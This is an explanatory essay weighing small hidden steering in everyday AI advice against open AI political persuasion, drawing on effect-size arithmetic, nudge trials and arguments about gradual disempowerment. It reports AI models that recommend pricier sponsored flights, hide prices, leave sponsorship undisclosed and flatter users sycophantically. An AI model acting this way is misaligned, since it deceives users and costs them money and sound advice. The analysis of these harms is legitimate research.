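# Small Steering in Everyday AI Advice Compared with AI Political Persuasion

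## What is being compared, and the terms needed

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are computer programs that hold conversations in ordinary language. People consult them about everyday decisions like what to buy, whether a symptom needs a doctor, or how to answer an angry sister. The assistants can also argue for a law or a candidate. Either kind of conversation can change what a person does, but Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) note in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* that earlier work on AI persuasion dealt largely with opinions on social and political issues.

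Suppose an assistant has two conversations. In the first, a woman asks for a kettle at around $40. The assistant describes three, starting with a $46 model that it calls the one that will last, and she buys it. The maker may pay the assistant's operator a commission, or the assistant may favor well-known brands without anyone paying for it. She cannot tell, and has no particular reason to wonder. In the second conversation, a man asks about a ballot measure on rent control. A campaign group has set the assistant up to win support for the measure, and for ten minutes it gives him reasons to vote yes. He knows that someone is trying to win his vote, and he can argue back.

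The claim under test is that the first kind of influence does more harm in total than the second because it is frequent, people trust it, and they do not notice it. Losing six dollars on a kettle is trivial for one buyer, but a great many people buy kettles. Critics of advertising in chatbots have voiced the worry behind the claim. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, a January 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, discusses both a hotel recommendation that earns a kickback and a political answer that a party has paid for, but does not rank them. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) write that low-level harm to individuals may amount to large-scale harm to a society. They give this possibility as a reason to measure small harms, but do not estimate the total.

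Trust looks like the weakest of the three reasons. Zac and Gal gave 265 people €15 each to spend on clothing. Those who shopped with a chatbot reported lower trust than those who used ordinary search, yet they spent more, on products with no better ratings. If that holds generally, everyday steering does not need much trust to work.

The opposing claim is that political persuasion, though rarer and easier to see, does more harm, mainly because more is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes the economic harms of manipulative advertising as less serious, and warns that systematic political manipulation may weaken democratic institutions and perhaps lead to tyranny. A vote also binds people whom nobody persuaded, whereas the woman with the kettle has spent only her own money. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political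 actions* (2026) reports experiments with 14,779 people in which conversations with AI changed real behaviour, including the signing of petitions. Persistence is the share of an effect that remains after a stated time. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports effects that had shrunk substantially but were still detectable five to ten months later. Everyday steering may also be easier to resist, since *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a short request from the user sharply cuts the rate of sponsored recommendations.

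### Steering, nudges and manipulation

*Steering* here means advice that makes a user more likely to choose one option for a reason other than the user's own interest, whether or not anyone intended it. Steering need not do much harm. Salvi and colleagues had people choose an e-book and picked the "sponsored" titles at random, so the books the chatbot steered readers toward were no worse in general than the others, though possibly a poorer fit. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested flight recommendations in which the sponsored ticket cost nearly twice as much as its rival. Because the same kind of influence can cause such different losses, aggregate harm, the total loss across all people and decisions after subtracting benefits, depends on the loss per decision as well as on how many decisions shift.

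*Choice architecture* is the way someone presents options, including their order, defaults and descriptions. Thaler, Sunstein and Balz's *Choice Architecture* gives the example of a school cafeteria where children are more likely to eat the food at eye level or at either end of the line. A *nudge* is a change in choice architecture that shifts behaviour without forbidding options or changing their cost much. Thaler and Sunstein introduced the word for influences meant to help people choose better, but a seller can use the same techniques. Listing the $46 kettle first is a nudge in this wider sense.

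An assistant that recommends three products has to put one of them first. Some defenders of nudging argue that deliberate arrangement is innocent because some arrangement is inevitable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a crowded subway car, where passengers can't avoid bumping into one another, but this does not excuse a man who uses the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the door.

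*Persuasion*, as Akbulut and colleagues use the word, covers any influence directed at changing a belief or a behaviour, and *political persuasion* is an attempt to change someone's view of a policy, party or candidate, or their vote. *Manipulation* is influence that works by bypassing or weakening a person's reasoning. Much steering leaves reasoning intact, so manipulation is the narrower charge. (Some manipulation is for the target's own good, and falls outside steering altogether.)

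Philosophers have not defined manipulation much more precisely than that. One influential account, by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, equates manipulation with hidden influence, but nagging and guilt trips are manipulative and obvious. Bypassing reason is not much better as a strict test. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that it counts some innocent influence as manipulation and misses some real manipulation. A graphic warning about smoking, for instance, may move people through emotion alone, and few would call it manipulative. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) adds that many real conversations mix rational and manipulative persuasion, so the two are hard to separate in practice even where the theory is clear.

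Steering is the more workable term for comparing totals because it doesn't require an observer to determine what happened in the user's mind. But it does require some idea of what the user's interest was and why the advice came out as it did.

### Three cases near the border

The sponsored recommendation is the clearest case of steering. Wu and colleagues put the sponsorship in the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model before any user arrives, and worded it as a suggestion. Of 23 models, 18 recommended the more expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. Whether this is also manipulation depends on how the model does it. A traveller who is told the price and the sponsorship can still judge the recommendation. But some models concealed prices when the comparison was unfavourable, and GPT-5.1 did not disclose the sponsorship 89% of the time. Both behaviours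 are much closer to weakening someone's reasoning.

Suppose the assistant recommends the $46 kettle because it has misread the warranty. The advice is wrong, but it is not steering, because the assistant chose the kettle that served the user best as far as it could tell. Mistakes can amount to steering when they consistently favour the same kind of product. Zac and Gal found that chatbots drew shoppers' attention to established brands, whereas ordinary shopping search favours best-sellers. Someone reading a single answer could not distinguish this tendency from an honest error. It shows only across many conversations, so steering is sometimes a property of a pattern of advice rather than of any individual reply.

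In the third case, a user describes a quarrel with his brother, and the assistant tells him that his anger is entirely justified and that his brother owes him an apology. This is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. A good test is whether the brother would have received the same support if he had given his own side. If he would, the reply depends more on who asked than on what happened, and the user becomes less likely to apologise, for a reason unrelated to how the quarrel will turn out for him. The reply counts as steering as long as "interest" refers to the outcome of the user's decision, not to his enjoyment of the reply.

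Whether the flattery is manipulative depends on the definition. Akbulut and colleagues require that the manipulator deliberately circumvent the target's reasoning, and it is unclear whether a flattering model does this deliberately. The philosopher Michael Klenk requires only that the manipulator influence someone while disregarding whether the method reveals good reasons to that person. The reply to the angry brother seems to fit Klenk's definition.

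### Topic and salience

*Salience* is how readily the person being influenced, and outside observers, notice the influence. Salvi and colleagues measured it for the person being influenced by asking participants, after the book-choosing task, whether they had noticed any promotion and, if so, of which products. Each participant's score was the share of the products they named that were actually sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no promotion. When the chatbot actively promoted sponsored books without disclosure, the average score was 17.9%. A "Sponsored" label and a warning in advance raised it only to 35.1%, so a label does not guarantee that people will recognise influence.

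Questions of this kind are a limited measure. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that people can be mistaken about how a system works, and that its designers may not fully understand it either. Users may also misread behaviour they notice. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) cites research in which users mistook some manipulative chatbot behaviour for ordinary assistance.

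The topic of AI influence and its visibility vary separately, so political influence can be hidden and commercial influence can be in plain view. Fortune (2024) reported a Cornell University experiment in which people wrote an essay with an AI assistant that had a hidden viewpoint. Their opinions shifted towards that viewpoint, an effect that the senior researcher, Mor Naaman, calls "latent persuasion". *Reactive Writers* (2026) cites earlier studies in which opinionated writing assistants changed minds across a range of social issues. Plenty of commercial influence, on the other hand, is visible. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises to label advertisements as sponsored, separate them visually from the answer and keep them away from topics such as health and politics.

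| | Hard to notice | Easy to notice |
|---|---|---|
| **Everyday advice** | A kettle recommendation tilted by a commission; a flattering reply about a quarrel | A labelled advertisement below the answer |
| **Political persuasion** | A writing assistant with a slant unknown to the writer | A chatbot that openly argues for a ballot measure |

The claim compares hidden steering in everyday advice with open political argument. These differ in both topic and concealment, so if the everyday advice turned out worse, the comparison alone would not show which difference was responsible. Hidden political influence is a difficult case for the claim. If influence is dangerous because people do not notice it, then a politically slanted writing assistant poses the same danger with higher stakes. A defender of the claim has to argue that people ask for everyday advice so much more often that this outweighs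 the difference in stakes.

### Where steering comes from

The simplest source of steering is an instruction from a sponsor or operator. Someone adds a sentence to the system prompt, as Wu and colleagues did, and the recommendations change. Because the instruction exists as text, an investigator with access can find it and a regulator can forbid it. But outsiders usually have no access, and Salvi and colleagues note that auditing these systems is hard without their objectives and logs.

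Bias acquired in training does not come from any such text. The models plausibly lean towards famous brands because those brands appear so often in the writing they learned from, though Zac and Gal's experiment does not isolate a cause. This kind of bias can arise without anyone intending it, and the company that runs the assistant may not know about it.

Steering can also come from optimisation for user approval. Companies train models to match users' preferences, partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model's answers are scored and the model is adjusted to produce more answers like those that score well. If people give higher scores to replies that take their side, the model becomes more likely to side with users. The Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, imagines a similar commercial process, in which a system learns by trial and error to steer conversations gently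 because this turns queries into sales. In that case, no one would have written an instruction to steer.

These differences affect which remedies work. A rule requiring disclosure of sponsorship can cover a paid recommendation but not a flattering reply, which has no sponsor. OpenAI's assurance that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers also concerns payment, so an assistant could fully comply with it and still favour big brands or tell users what they like to hear.

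### How researchers express an effect

Suppose 200 people want to buy a kettle. Researchers randomly assign 100 to use ordinary search and the other 100 to use an assistant that favours a $46 model. Twenty people in the search group buy that model, compared with 25 in the assistant group.

The searchers are the *control group*. Without them, the assistant would seem to have sold 25 kettles, when about 20 of those people would have bought the same one anyway. The *net effect* is the difference between what people did after the influence and what a comparable group did without it. Here that is a rise from 20% to 25%, or five *percentage points*. The same rise can be described as a 25% increase in sales, which sounds much larger.

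An *odds ratio* compares odds instead of percentages. The odds of buying were 20 to 80 in the control group, or 0.25, and 25 to 75 with the assistant, or 0.33. The odds ratio is the second divided by the first, about 1.33. A ratio of 1 would mean no effect. Odds ratios can make large effects look even larger. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 22.4% of people chose a sponsored book through search, and 61.2% did when a chatbot promoted it. The second rate is 38.8 points higher than the first, or 2.7 times as high, but the odds ratio is roughly 5.5.

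For outcomes that are amounts, researchers often use a *standardised effect size*, written *d*. It is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals spread around the average. If the searchers' total shopping bill averaged $60, the other group's averaged $61 and the standard deviation was $10, then *d* is 0.1. A shift of two points on a 100-point opinion scale with a standard deviation of 20 also gives 0.1. Researchers can therefore put spending and opinions on one scale, but equal values of *d* do not mean equal harm.

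A five-point effect is also hard to establish. With 100 people in each group, chance would often produce a gap that big, and researchers would need about 1,100 in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Control groups also differ. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, they read cards that already favoured one side, so the odds ratios measure what a chatbot adds beyond slanted text. That is a harder test than a comparison with neutral information.

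## How small influences add up, and how different harms can be weighed

An experiment gives the net effect for one kind of choice, such as five extra buyers in every hundred. An estimate of aggregate harm also needs the number of people and decisions, the share of advice that carries steering, and the cost of a changed choice. These numbers multiply:

*aggregate harm = people × decisions per person × share of advice that carries steering × change in choice probability × loss per changed choice*

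In an example with invented figures, 100 million people each bring 50 decisions a year to an assistant, which makes 5 billion pieces of advice. Steering is present in 10% of these, or 500 million. It raises the chance that the user picks the favoured option by 2 percentage points, so it changes 10 million choices. If each changed choice loses the user $5, the total loss is $50 million a year, or 50 cents per user. The same harm can be made to look serious or minor by choosing which of these two figures to quote.

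Doubling any factor doubles the total, so the arithmetic alone doesn't make one factor more important than another. But guesses about some factors can be further off than guesses about others. The table changes one factor at a time, again with invented values, and leaves the others as above.

| Factor | Low value | Total | High value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 million | $25 million | 1 billion | $500 million |
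| Decisions per person a year | 10 | $10 million | 200 | $200 million |
| Share of advice with steering | 1% | $5 million | 50% | $250 million |
| Change in choice probability | 0.5 points | $12.5 million | 40 points | $1 billion |
| Loss per changed choice | 10 cents | $1 million | $500 | $5 billion |

The loss per changed choice affects the total most, because the same two-point shift can apply to choosing a kettle or a mortgage. The loss can also be close to zero. Salvi and colleagues picked the sponsored books at random, so even the large shift they measured may have harmed readers very little. A total based on user numbers and persuasion rates, with no estimate of the loss, is a poor guide to harm.

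An average loss of $5 may leave out a few very large ones. If one changed choice in a thousand costs $10,000, because it involves a bad loan or a late visit to a doctor, that affects 10,000 people and adds $100 million, twice as much as all the ordinary losses combined. Averages also understate the total if steering is strongest where the most money is at stake. Suppose half of the steered advice shifts choices by 1 point, at a loss of $1 per changed choice, and the other half shifts them by 3 points, at a loss of $9. The averages are still 2 points and $5, but the total rises from $50 million to $70 million.

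The measured harm also depends on the baseline. A user who saves $20 a year thanks to an assistant and loses 50 cents to its steering is better off than she would be without the assistant. But she is 50 cents worse off than she would be with the same assistant and no steering, and this comparison isolates the harm from steering. Much of that 50 cents goes to a seller, so buyers lose more than the economy as a whole does.

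### When small influences cancel

If 10,000 pieces of advice each move $1 of spending towards or away from a brand at random, the net shift will typically be only about $100, because the typical size of a sum of independent errors grows with the square root of their number. If every piece of advice moves $1 towards the brand, the net shift is $10,000.

Errors that are only partly correlated can still add up to a large sum. Correlation measures how closely two errors move together, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. A correlation of 0.01 between any two of the 10,000 errors raises the typical sum from $100 to about $1,000. When millions of people consult the same model, their errors have a common source, so some correlation is likely.

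When AI assistants steer people in opposite directions, the effects can cancel out for competing brands but not for buyers. If one assistant sends a shopper to an overpriced kettle from brand A and another sends a second shopper to an overpriced kettle from brand B, market shares stay the same but both shoppers overpay. In an election, an assistant that pushes one voter to the left and another to the right leaves the result unchanged. A variety of assistants with different leanings therefore protects elections better than it protects shoppers, which supports the claim that everyday steering does more harm than political persuasion. Elections lose this protection if most people rely on one or two models that lean the same way.

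Influence that reaches everyone equally is also the hardest to detect. In *Sick individuals and sick populations*, the epidemiologist Rose (1985) argues that if everyone in a population has the same exposure to a cause of disease, comparing the sick with the healthy will miss that cause and find only what makes some people more susceptible. In his example, everyone in Scotland had soft water, so a study of Scots alone could not have shown whether it was bad for them. The possible effect appeared only when researchers studied regions with a wider range of water hardness. Marmot makes the same point in *Economic and social determinants of disease*, noting that smoking would not have looked like a cause of lung cancer if everyone had smoked the same amount.

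If nearly everyone used one assistant that favoured famous brands, comparing its users with each other would likewise show only which of them were most easily swayed. To detect the steering, researchers would need to compare them with people who used a different assistant or none.

### Repeated influence on one person

The product counts each decision once. This works for purchases, because the woman who overpaid for her kettle has lost the money whether or not she remembers the conversation. But with attitudes and habits, part of the effect of an earlier push may remain when the next one comes.

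Let *s* be the shift from one push and *r* the retention, meaning its persistence until the next push. Just after the second push the total shift is *s + sr*. After the third it is *s + sr + sr²*, and so on. Because *r* is less than 1, the sum approaches a limit:

*limit = s / (1 − r)*

At this level, the amount that fades between two pushes equals the amount that a new push adds.

Retention must be measured over the interval between pushes. If 40% of an effect remains after a month, about 97% remains after a day, since 0.97 multiplied by itself 30 times is about 0.4. More exactly, 3.01% fades each day, so the combined effect of daily 0.1-point pushes levels off near 0.1 ÷ 0.0301, or 3.3 points. A single 10-point push falls to 4 points after one month and 1.6 after two. If both start on the same day, the daily pushes have the larger effect after about six and a half weeks.

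In this model, the daily pushes have more effect over a year because they total 36.5 points, compared with 10 for the single push, not because they are more frequent. But the single push can have more effect on a particular day if it is timed well. If a campaign makes its 10-point push the day before an election, nearly all of the effect remains when people vote, while the daily pushes contribute only 3.3 points. For a loss that builds up all year, such as the cost of a bad spending habit, the average level of influence matters more, and the daily pushes produce an average over three times as high.

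The result depends heavily on retention. The same daily push would settle at 1.4 points with 10% monthly retention and at 28.5 points with 90%. Experiments have followed the effects of AI political persuasion for months, but retention may differ between topics, so anyone who argues that everyday pushes accumulate needs a retention figure for everyday advice.

The formula also rests on two assumptions. Additivity means that the hundredth push has as much effect as the first. Exponential decay means that the same fraction of what is left fades in every period. Anvari, Kievit and colleagues, in *Not all effects are indispensable*, list several processes that break such assumptions:

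- People may stop responding to a stimulus they meet often (habituation). If each daily push is 1% weaker than the last, the shift in the example peaks at about 1.9 points after eight weeks and then falls towards zero.
- People may push back when they sense pressure (reactance), although hidden steering gives them less to react to.
- Some states return to a set point. Happiness often does so after a change in circumstances, and a small push may be too weak to establish a new set point.
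- There may be little room left to move. In a street experiment by Stanley Milgram and colleagues, more passers-by looked up at an empty sky when more people were already doing so, but beyond five people the extra effect was small.

Other departures make accumulation worse. If a tenth of each daily push never fades and the rest fades as before, the total shift is about 6.6 points after a year and keeps rising without limit. Effects can also spread from person to person. Anvari and colleagues cite a trial with 61 million Facebook users in which messages about voting also changed the behaviour of the recipients' close friends.

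### Small effects in medicine, baseball and psychology

Public health has dealt for decades with large totals made up of small individual effects. Suppose a million people each have a 0.2% risk of a disease and another 10,000 each have a 5% risk. The low-risk group produces 2,000 cases and the high-risk group only 500. *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* restates Rose's argument and its consequence, which Rose called the *prevention paradox*: a measure can bring a large benefit to a population but very little to each person who takes part.

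*Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* points out that public support for such measures may be weak because the people who take part see little reward. A rule that saves each user 50 cents a year has the same problem, even if it saves $50 million in total.

The paradox doesn't hold for every disease. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* explains that where most cases arise among people at high risk, concentrating on them can be more efficient. Everyday steering may include both patterns. Overpriced kettles probably cause small losses for many buyers. But in the earlier example, the 10,000 people who each lose $10,000 account for two-thirds of the total loss, so protecting them would do more good than removing every ordinary loss.

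Small effects can also look unimportant because of the statistic used to describe them. Abelson (1985), in *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, asked how much of the variation in whether a professional baseball player gets a hit comes from differences in skill. He used an average success rate of 27% per turn at bat, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points between players. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the total variance of a yes-or-no outcome with a 27% chance is 0.27 × 0.73. The share due to skill is therefore 0.025² ÷ (0.27 × 0.73), or about 0.3%. When Abelson asked students and staff in Yale's psychology department to estimate this share, the median of 61 answers was 25%.

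Skill still matters a great deal over a season because it affects every turn. On Abelson's figures, differences in skill account for about 61% of the variation in players' averages over 500 turns. James Hanley, who taught biostatistics at McGill University, objected in an unpublished draft that the paradox largely reflects the use of a yes-or-no outcome. A batter either gets a hit or doesn't, so a single turn is hard to predict even with precise knowledge of his skill. Purchases are also yes-or-no outcomes. If steering raises the chance of buying one kettle from 20% to 22%, the steering explains about 0.06% of the variation in who buys it, but it can still change 10 million choices.

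Marmot reports a similar contrast from a study of British civil servants. Age, smoking and job level together explained only 7% of the individual variation in deaths from lung cancer, since most smokers do not die of it. But 95% of those who did die of it were smokers.

Abelson named the persuasive effects of advertising as another process that might accumulate, but did not show that they do. Psychologists have since argued about how much to read into such possibilities. Götz, Gosling and Rentfrow (2021), in *Small Effects*, defend small effects on the ground that complex behaviour has many causes, each likely to contribute little. A field that publishes only large effects will reward inflated findings and overlook real but small ones.

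Anvari and colleagues accept that small effects can matter, but they object that researchers have begun to assume that they do. By February 2022, Götz and colleagues' article had been cited 48 times, and 31 of those citations were used to justify the importance of some effect. None of the citing articles discussed reasons why the effect might not be important. Anvari and colleagues want anyone who argues that small effects accumulate to name the process that would amplify the effect outside the laboratory, and to explain why processes such as habituation would not cancel it.

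Both sides have a point about steering, but about different calculations. Multiplying a loss by the number of buyers requires no psychological theory, but it does assume that the tilt affects choices outside the experiment about as much as inside it. The claim that daily flattery gradually changes someone's character depends on effects accumulating within one person, and Anvari and colleagues' demand for proof fully applies to it. A suitable test would randomly assign people to a tilted or a neutral assistant for several months and repeatedly measure the gap between the groups. A steady gap in purchases would support multiplying the loss by the number of buyers, and a widening gap in attitudes would support accumulation.

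### Elections and other thresholds

Losses from purchases are roughly proportional to the number of choices changed. An election has a threshold, so a small shift in votes usually does not change who wins, but occasionally it does.

Suppose an AI campaign reaches 5% of 10 million voters, or 500,000 people, and 3% of them switch to the candidate it supports. Each of those 15,000 people takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin changes by 30,000 votes, or 0.3 percentage points. If the same people stayed at home instead, the change would be about half as large. A 0.3-point shift would change the winner if the supported candidate would otherwise have lost by 0.2 points, but not if they would have lost by two.

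The expected harm is the chance that the shift is decisive multiplied by the cost of the worse result. If the chance is 2% and the worse government costs each voter $1,000 over a four-year term (both numbers are invented), the expected harm to 10 million voters is 2% of $10 billion, or $200 million. At the earlier figure of 50 cents per person a year, everyday steering would cost the same people $20 million over four years. Political persuasion therefore looks ten times worse, but the ranking is sensitive to the invented numbers. The two harms would be equal if the worse government cost each voter only $100, or if the chance of a decisive shift were 0.2%.

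The example also assumes that the campaign favours the worse candidate and that nobody campaigns against it. An opposing campaign with the same reach would cancel most of the effect. Sellers compete too, but competition between steered recommendations can leave every buyer worse off, as in the example of the two overpriced kettles.

Small everyday losses can also cross thresholds. An extra $5 charge is trivial for most people, but it may cause an overdraft for someone with $4 in the bank. Advice that leads someone to wait another week before seeing a doctor usually makes no difference but is occasionally fatal. Multiplying by an average loss is valid here only if the average includes such rare cases.

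### Reversibility and concentration of power

People can undo some losses and not others. A shopper can return a kettle, and voters can remove a government at the next election if elections stay free. But a patient who has missed the time when treatment would have worked cannot undo the delay. Irreversible harm can therefore happen outside politics too, although a government that rigs the next election can make a political loss permanent for a whole country.

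Comparing harms requires counting how long each one lasts. A loss of $50 million a year that regulators stop after three years comes to $150 million. A loss of $10 million a year that nobody ever stops will pass that total after 15 years. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly distinguishes between people having little influence over society today and having little chance of ever regaining it. Disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost their influence and will never have a realistic way to get it back.

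Who gains from the influence also matters. Buyers lose the same $50 million whether it goes to thousands of small sellers or to the one company that runs the assistant, but the single company gains much more power. It also keeps the ability to steer users. A company that can favour a brand by adding a sentence to the system prompt could try to favour a political party the same way, so everyday steering can build a capacity for political influence long before anyone uses it.

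### Whether trivial losses can outweigh a grave one

If we simply add up losses, a million people losing $1 each is as bad as one person losing $1 million. Many philosophers reject this. The best-known example comes from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). An accident in a television station leaves a technician trapped and receiving painful electric shocks. To rescue him at once, the station would have to interrupt a World Cup broadcast for 15 minutes. Scanlon holds that the station must interrupt the match however many people are watching, because no viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as the technician's.

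Alastair Norcross argues the opposite in *Comparing Harms* (1997), that enough mild headaches could be worse than a death. He notes that a lower speed limit would save lives while slightly inconveniencing a great many drivers, yet most people do not believe that governments must impose it. He also argues by small steps. It seems worse for many people to suffer something slightly less bad than death than for one person to die, and worse again for far more people to suffer something slightly milder. Repeating this step enough times leads to the conclusion that some number of mild headaches is worse than a death.

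Someone who agrees with Norcross can multiply the harm per person by the number of people. For someone who agrees with Scanlon, a loss of 50 cents per user may count for nothing against a grave harm, however many users there are. Political harms are often small for each person too, so Scanlon's view supports the claim that political persuasion is worse less than it first seems to. In the election example, 10 million voters each lose a moderate $1,000, while the harms of everyday steering include 10,000 people losing $10,000 each. On Scanlon's view, those 10,000 people and anyone whom a government imprisons unjustly have strong complaints, while the overcharged kettle buyer and the slightly overtaxed voter have weak ones. The ethical dispute therefore affects which cases count within each topic more than it affects which topic is worse.

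How serious a loss seems also depends on whether it is judged before or after it happens. Beforehand, each of the 100 million users has a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $10,000, an expected loss of about $1. Afterwards, 10,000 people have lost the whole sum. Each user has only a trivial complaint about the risk, but those who lost the money have a serious one about the result. Cambridge Public Health's *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine* raises a more basic doubt about whether an individual's risk is an independent quantity that can be measured like blood pressure.

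### From everyday reliance to gradual disempowerment

So far the worst outcomes of everyday steering have been individual tragedies. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a way in which ordinary reliance on AI could end in catastrophe for everyone, without any sudden takeover or any AI system that plans one. The argument has six premises:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently give people roughly what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
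2. People keep these systems in line deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because the systems depend on their work and thought. About 60% of US national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. States that live on oil revenue, by contrast, need their citizens less and can afford to listen to them less.
3. If AI takes over much of this work and thought, both kinds of control weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
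4. Some incentives already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans do.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can spread. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to influence both government policy and public attitudes.
6. If the systems drift together, people may end up unable to command resources or influence events. In the extreme case they could no longer secure food and shelter.

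Kulveit and colleagues count the last outcome as an existential catastrophe, a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Only the figures on labour and spending are measurements, and the rest is a forecast about conditions that have never existed. They note that it is hard to judge how much protection human labour provides because nobody has seen what happens without it.

Everyday AI advice can influence what people buy. When an assistant chooses a kettle, the buyer still pays for it, but her preferences have less influence on where her money goes. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Claude, connects such cases to the larger argument. It calls a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not really her own, or her actions do not fit her values. In one example, a woman who cares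 about a forest but is short of time has an AI draft her comment on a plan to clear it. If she submits a draft that misstates her position, she acts against her own values even though her views have not changed.

Sharma and colleagues rate severe cases as rare, but they argue that repeated small ones compound. A person who acts on a distorted belief ends up in circumstances that reflect the distortion, and makes the next decision from there. They also suggest that before AI replaces people outright, teams of humans and AI assistants may outcompete people who work alone, even if what the teams produce fits human values less well. The study measured neither the compounding nor the competition.

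The argument's weak point for the comparison with political persuasion is that its six premises are mainly about AI replacing human labour. They could all hold even if every assistant gave honest shopping advice, as long as AI did most of the work. If the economy still depended on human labour, steering alone would leave much of the protection in place. The argument therefore gives more reason to worry about dependence on AI than about biased product recommendations.

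The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes the conclusion itself. It argues that people would still own capital after wages disappeared, that AI could invest it for them, and that governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. People would also keep shaping culture as consumers, and would tend to imitate those who were visibly flourishing rather than those AI had exploited. Defenders of the disempowerment argument reply that property and taxes both depend on the state, so this solution makes people more dependent on a state that needs them less. They add that consumer demand is a weak check on culture because culture largely determines what consumers want.

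The essay's other main objection is that the people at the top are unlikely to lose control. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments. They have strong reasons to keep control, and if their AI systems are truthful, they will have plenty of warning that they are losing it. On this view, the likely result is extreme power for a small group rather than a loss of control by everyone. The essay guesses that universal disempowerment despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Concentration of power would still be bad for everyone else, and it would still be a political harm with partly economic causes.

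A slow process also gives people time to correct it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that worsens the problem but omit feedback that would slow it. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist, so a society is unlikely to slide into catastrophe without serious conflict. Jedlička expects the anticipation of powerful AI to cause major upheaval before the technology does. This resembles the earlier point about reactance and set points, in that the sum of small influences looks unstoppable only if one leaves out what counteracts them.

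Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, and answer that companies can use their growing wealth to influence the governments and public opinion that would otherwise restrain them. But the role of steering is clearest in a scenario that *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* constructs as the best case for the view it criticises. In it, companies sell subtly addictive and flattering assistants. Most users come to prefer assistants that play down the long-term risks, and they dismiss people who choose more truthful ones. Each flattering answer does little harm, but together they weaken the correction that Jedlička's objection depends on.

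## Field trials and meta-analyses of nudges

The two-point shift in the earlier examples was invented, but research on nudges provides measured effects. Nudges are small pushes in ordinary decisions, such as a simplified letter about a benefit or a savings plan that enrols workers unless they object. Researchers have compared hundreds of them with control groups. Most were meant to help the people who received them, so the trials show how far choices move and for how long, but not how much harm steering does.

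### Trials at two US government units

More than 200 teams around the world, often called nudge units, apply behavioural science to public services. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) obtained the records of two of the largest in the US, the federal Office of Evaluation Sciences and the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which worked mainly with cities. The average nudge from these units raised the share of people who took the encouraged action by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points for nudges in academic journals.

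The units kept a report on every trial, whether or not the nudge worked, so nobody could select only the successes. DellaVigna and Linos included 126 of the 165 trials, with 243 nudges and more than 23 million people. They excluded trials that lacked random assignment or a clear control group, offered money, or had an outcome other than yes or no. They also excluded two nudges that changed a default. Most of the remaining nudges were letters and emails, such as a reminder to service members to re-enrol in a savings plan, or a postcard urging residents to bring their homes up to code. In the control groups, 17.2% of people took the action, so the 1.4-percentage-point increase from nudges was a relative increase of about 8%.

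The same restrictions left 26 trials from journals, with 74 nudges and about 505,000 people. These trials were much smaller, with a median treatment group of 484 people, against 10,006 at the nudge units. The median nudge had to add 6.3 points for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. In a trial like that, an estimate must reach about 4.4 points to be statistically significant. If a nudge really adds 1.4 points, the estimate will be significant only when chance makes it about three times too large. Published averages will be far too high if researchers and journals prefer significant results.

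The journal trials show signs of this preference. The strongest result fell just above the usual threshold for significance in nine papers, and in an equally wide band just below it in only two. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that a trial without a significant result was about a tenth as likely to be published as a trial with one. The 2020 version of *RCTs to Scale* concluded that selective publication could explain the whole gap between 8.7 and 1.4 points. The published version attributes about 70% of the gap to selective publication and most of the rest to differences between the nudges, such as the more frequent use of face-to-face contact in the journal trials.

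Some of the journal results were also wrong. In *Meaningless Means #2*, a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2022) checked the largest effects first. The top three came from a Swedish supermarket where a person dressed as an employee talked to shoppers about organic bananas. Telling shoppers that organic bananas cost no more seemed to raise the organic share of sales from 25% to 76%, but the comparison was with the previous week's sales, not with a randomly chosen control group. Without the banana paper, the journal average falls from 8.7 points to 6.4. DellaVigna and Linos rechecked half of the journal effects, accepted the lower figure, and noted that it was still far above 1.4 points.

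Any estimate of harm depends heavily on which of these literatures it uses. In the earlier example, a shift of 1.4 points instead of two would lower the yearly loss from $50 million to $35 million, and a shift of 8.7 points would raise it to about $218 million. Intuition is a poor guide to which figure is right. When DellaVigna and Linos asked people to predict the nudge units' average, the median forecast was 4 points, nearly three times too high. People who ran nudge trials professionally came much closer, with a median of 1.95 points.

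### The dispute over the average nudge

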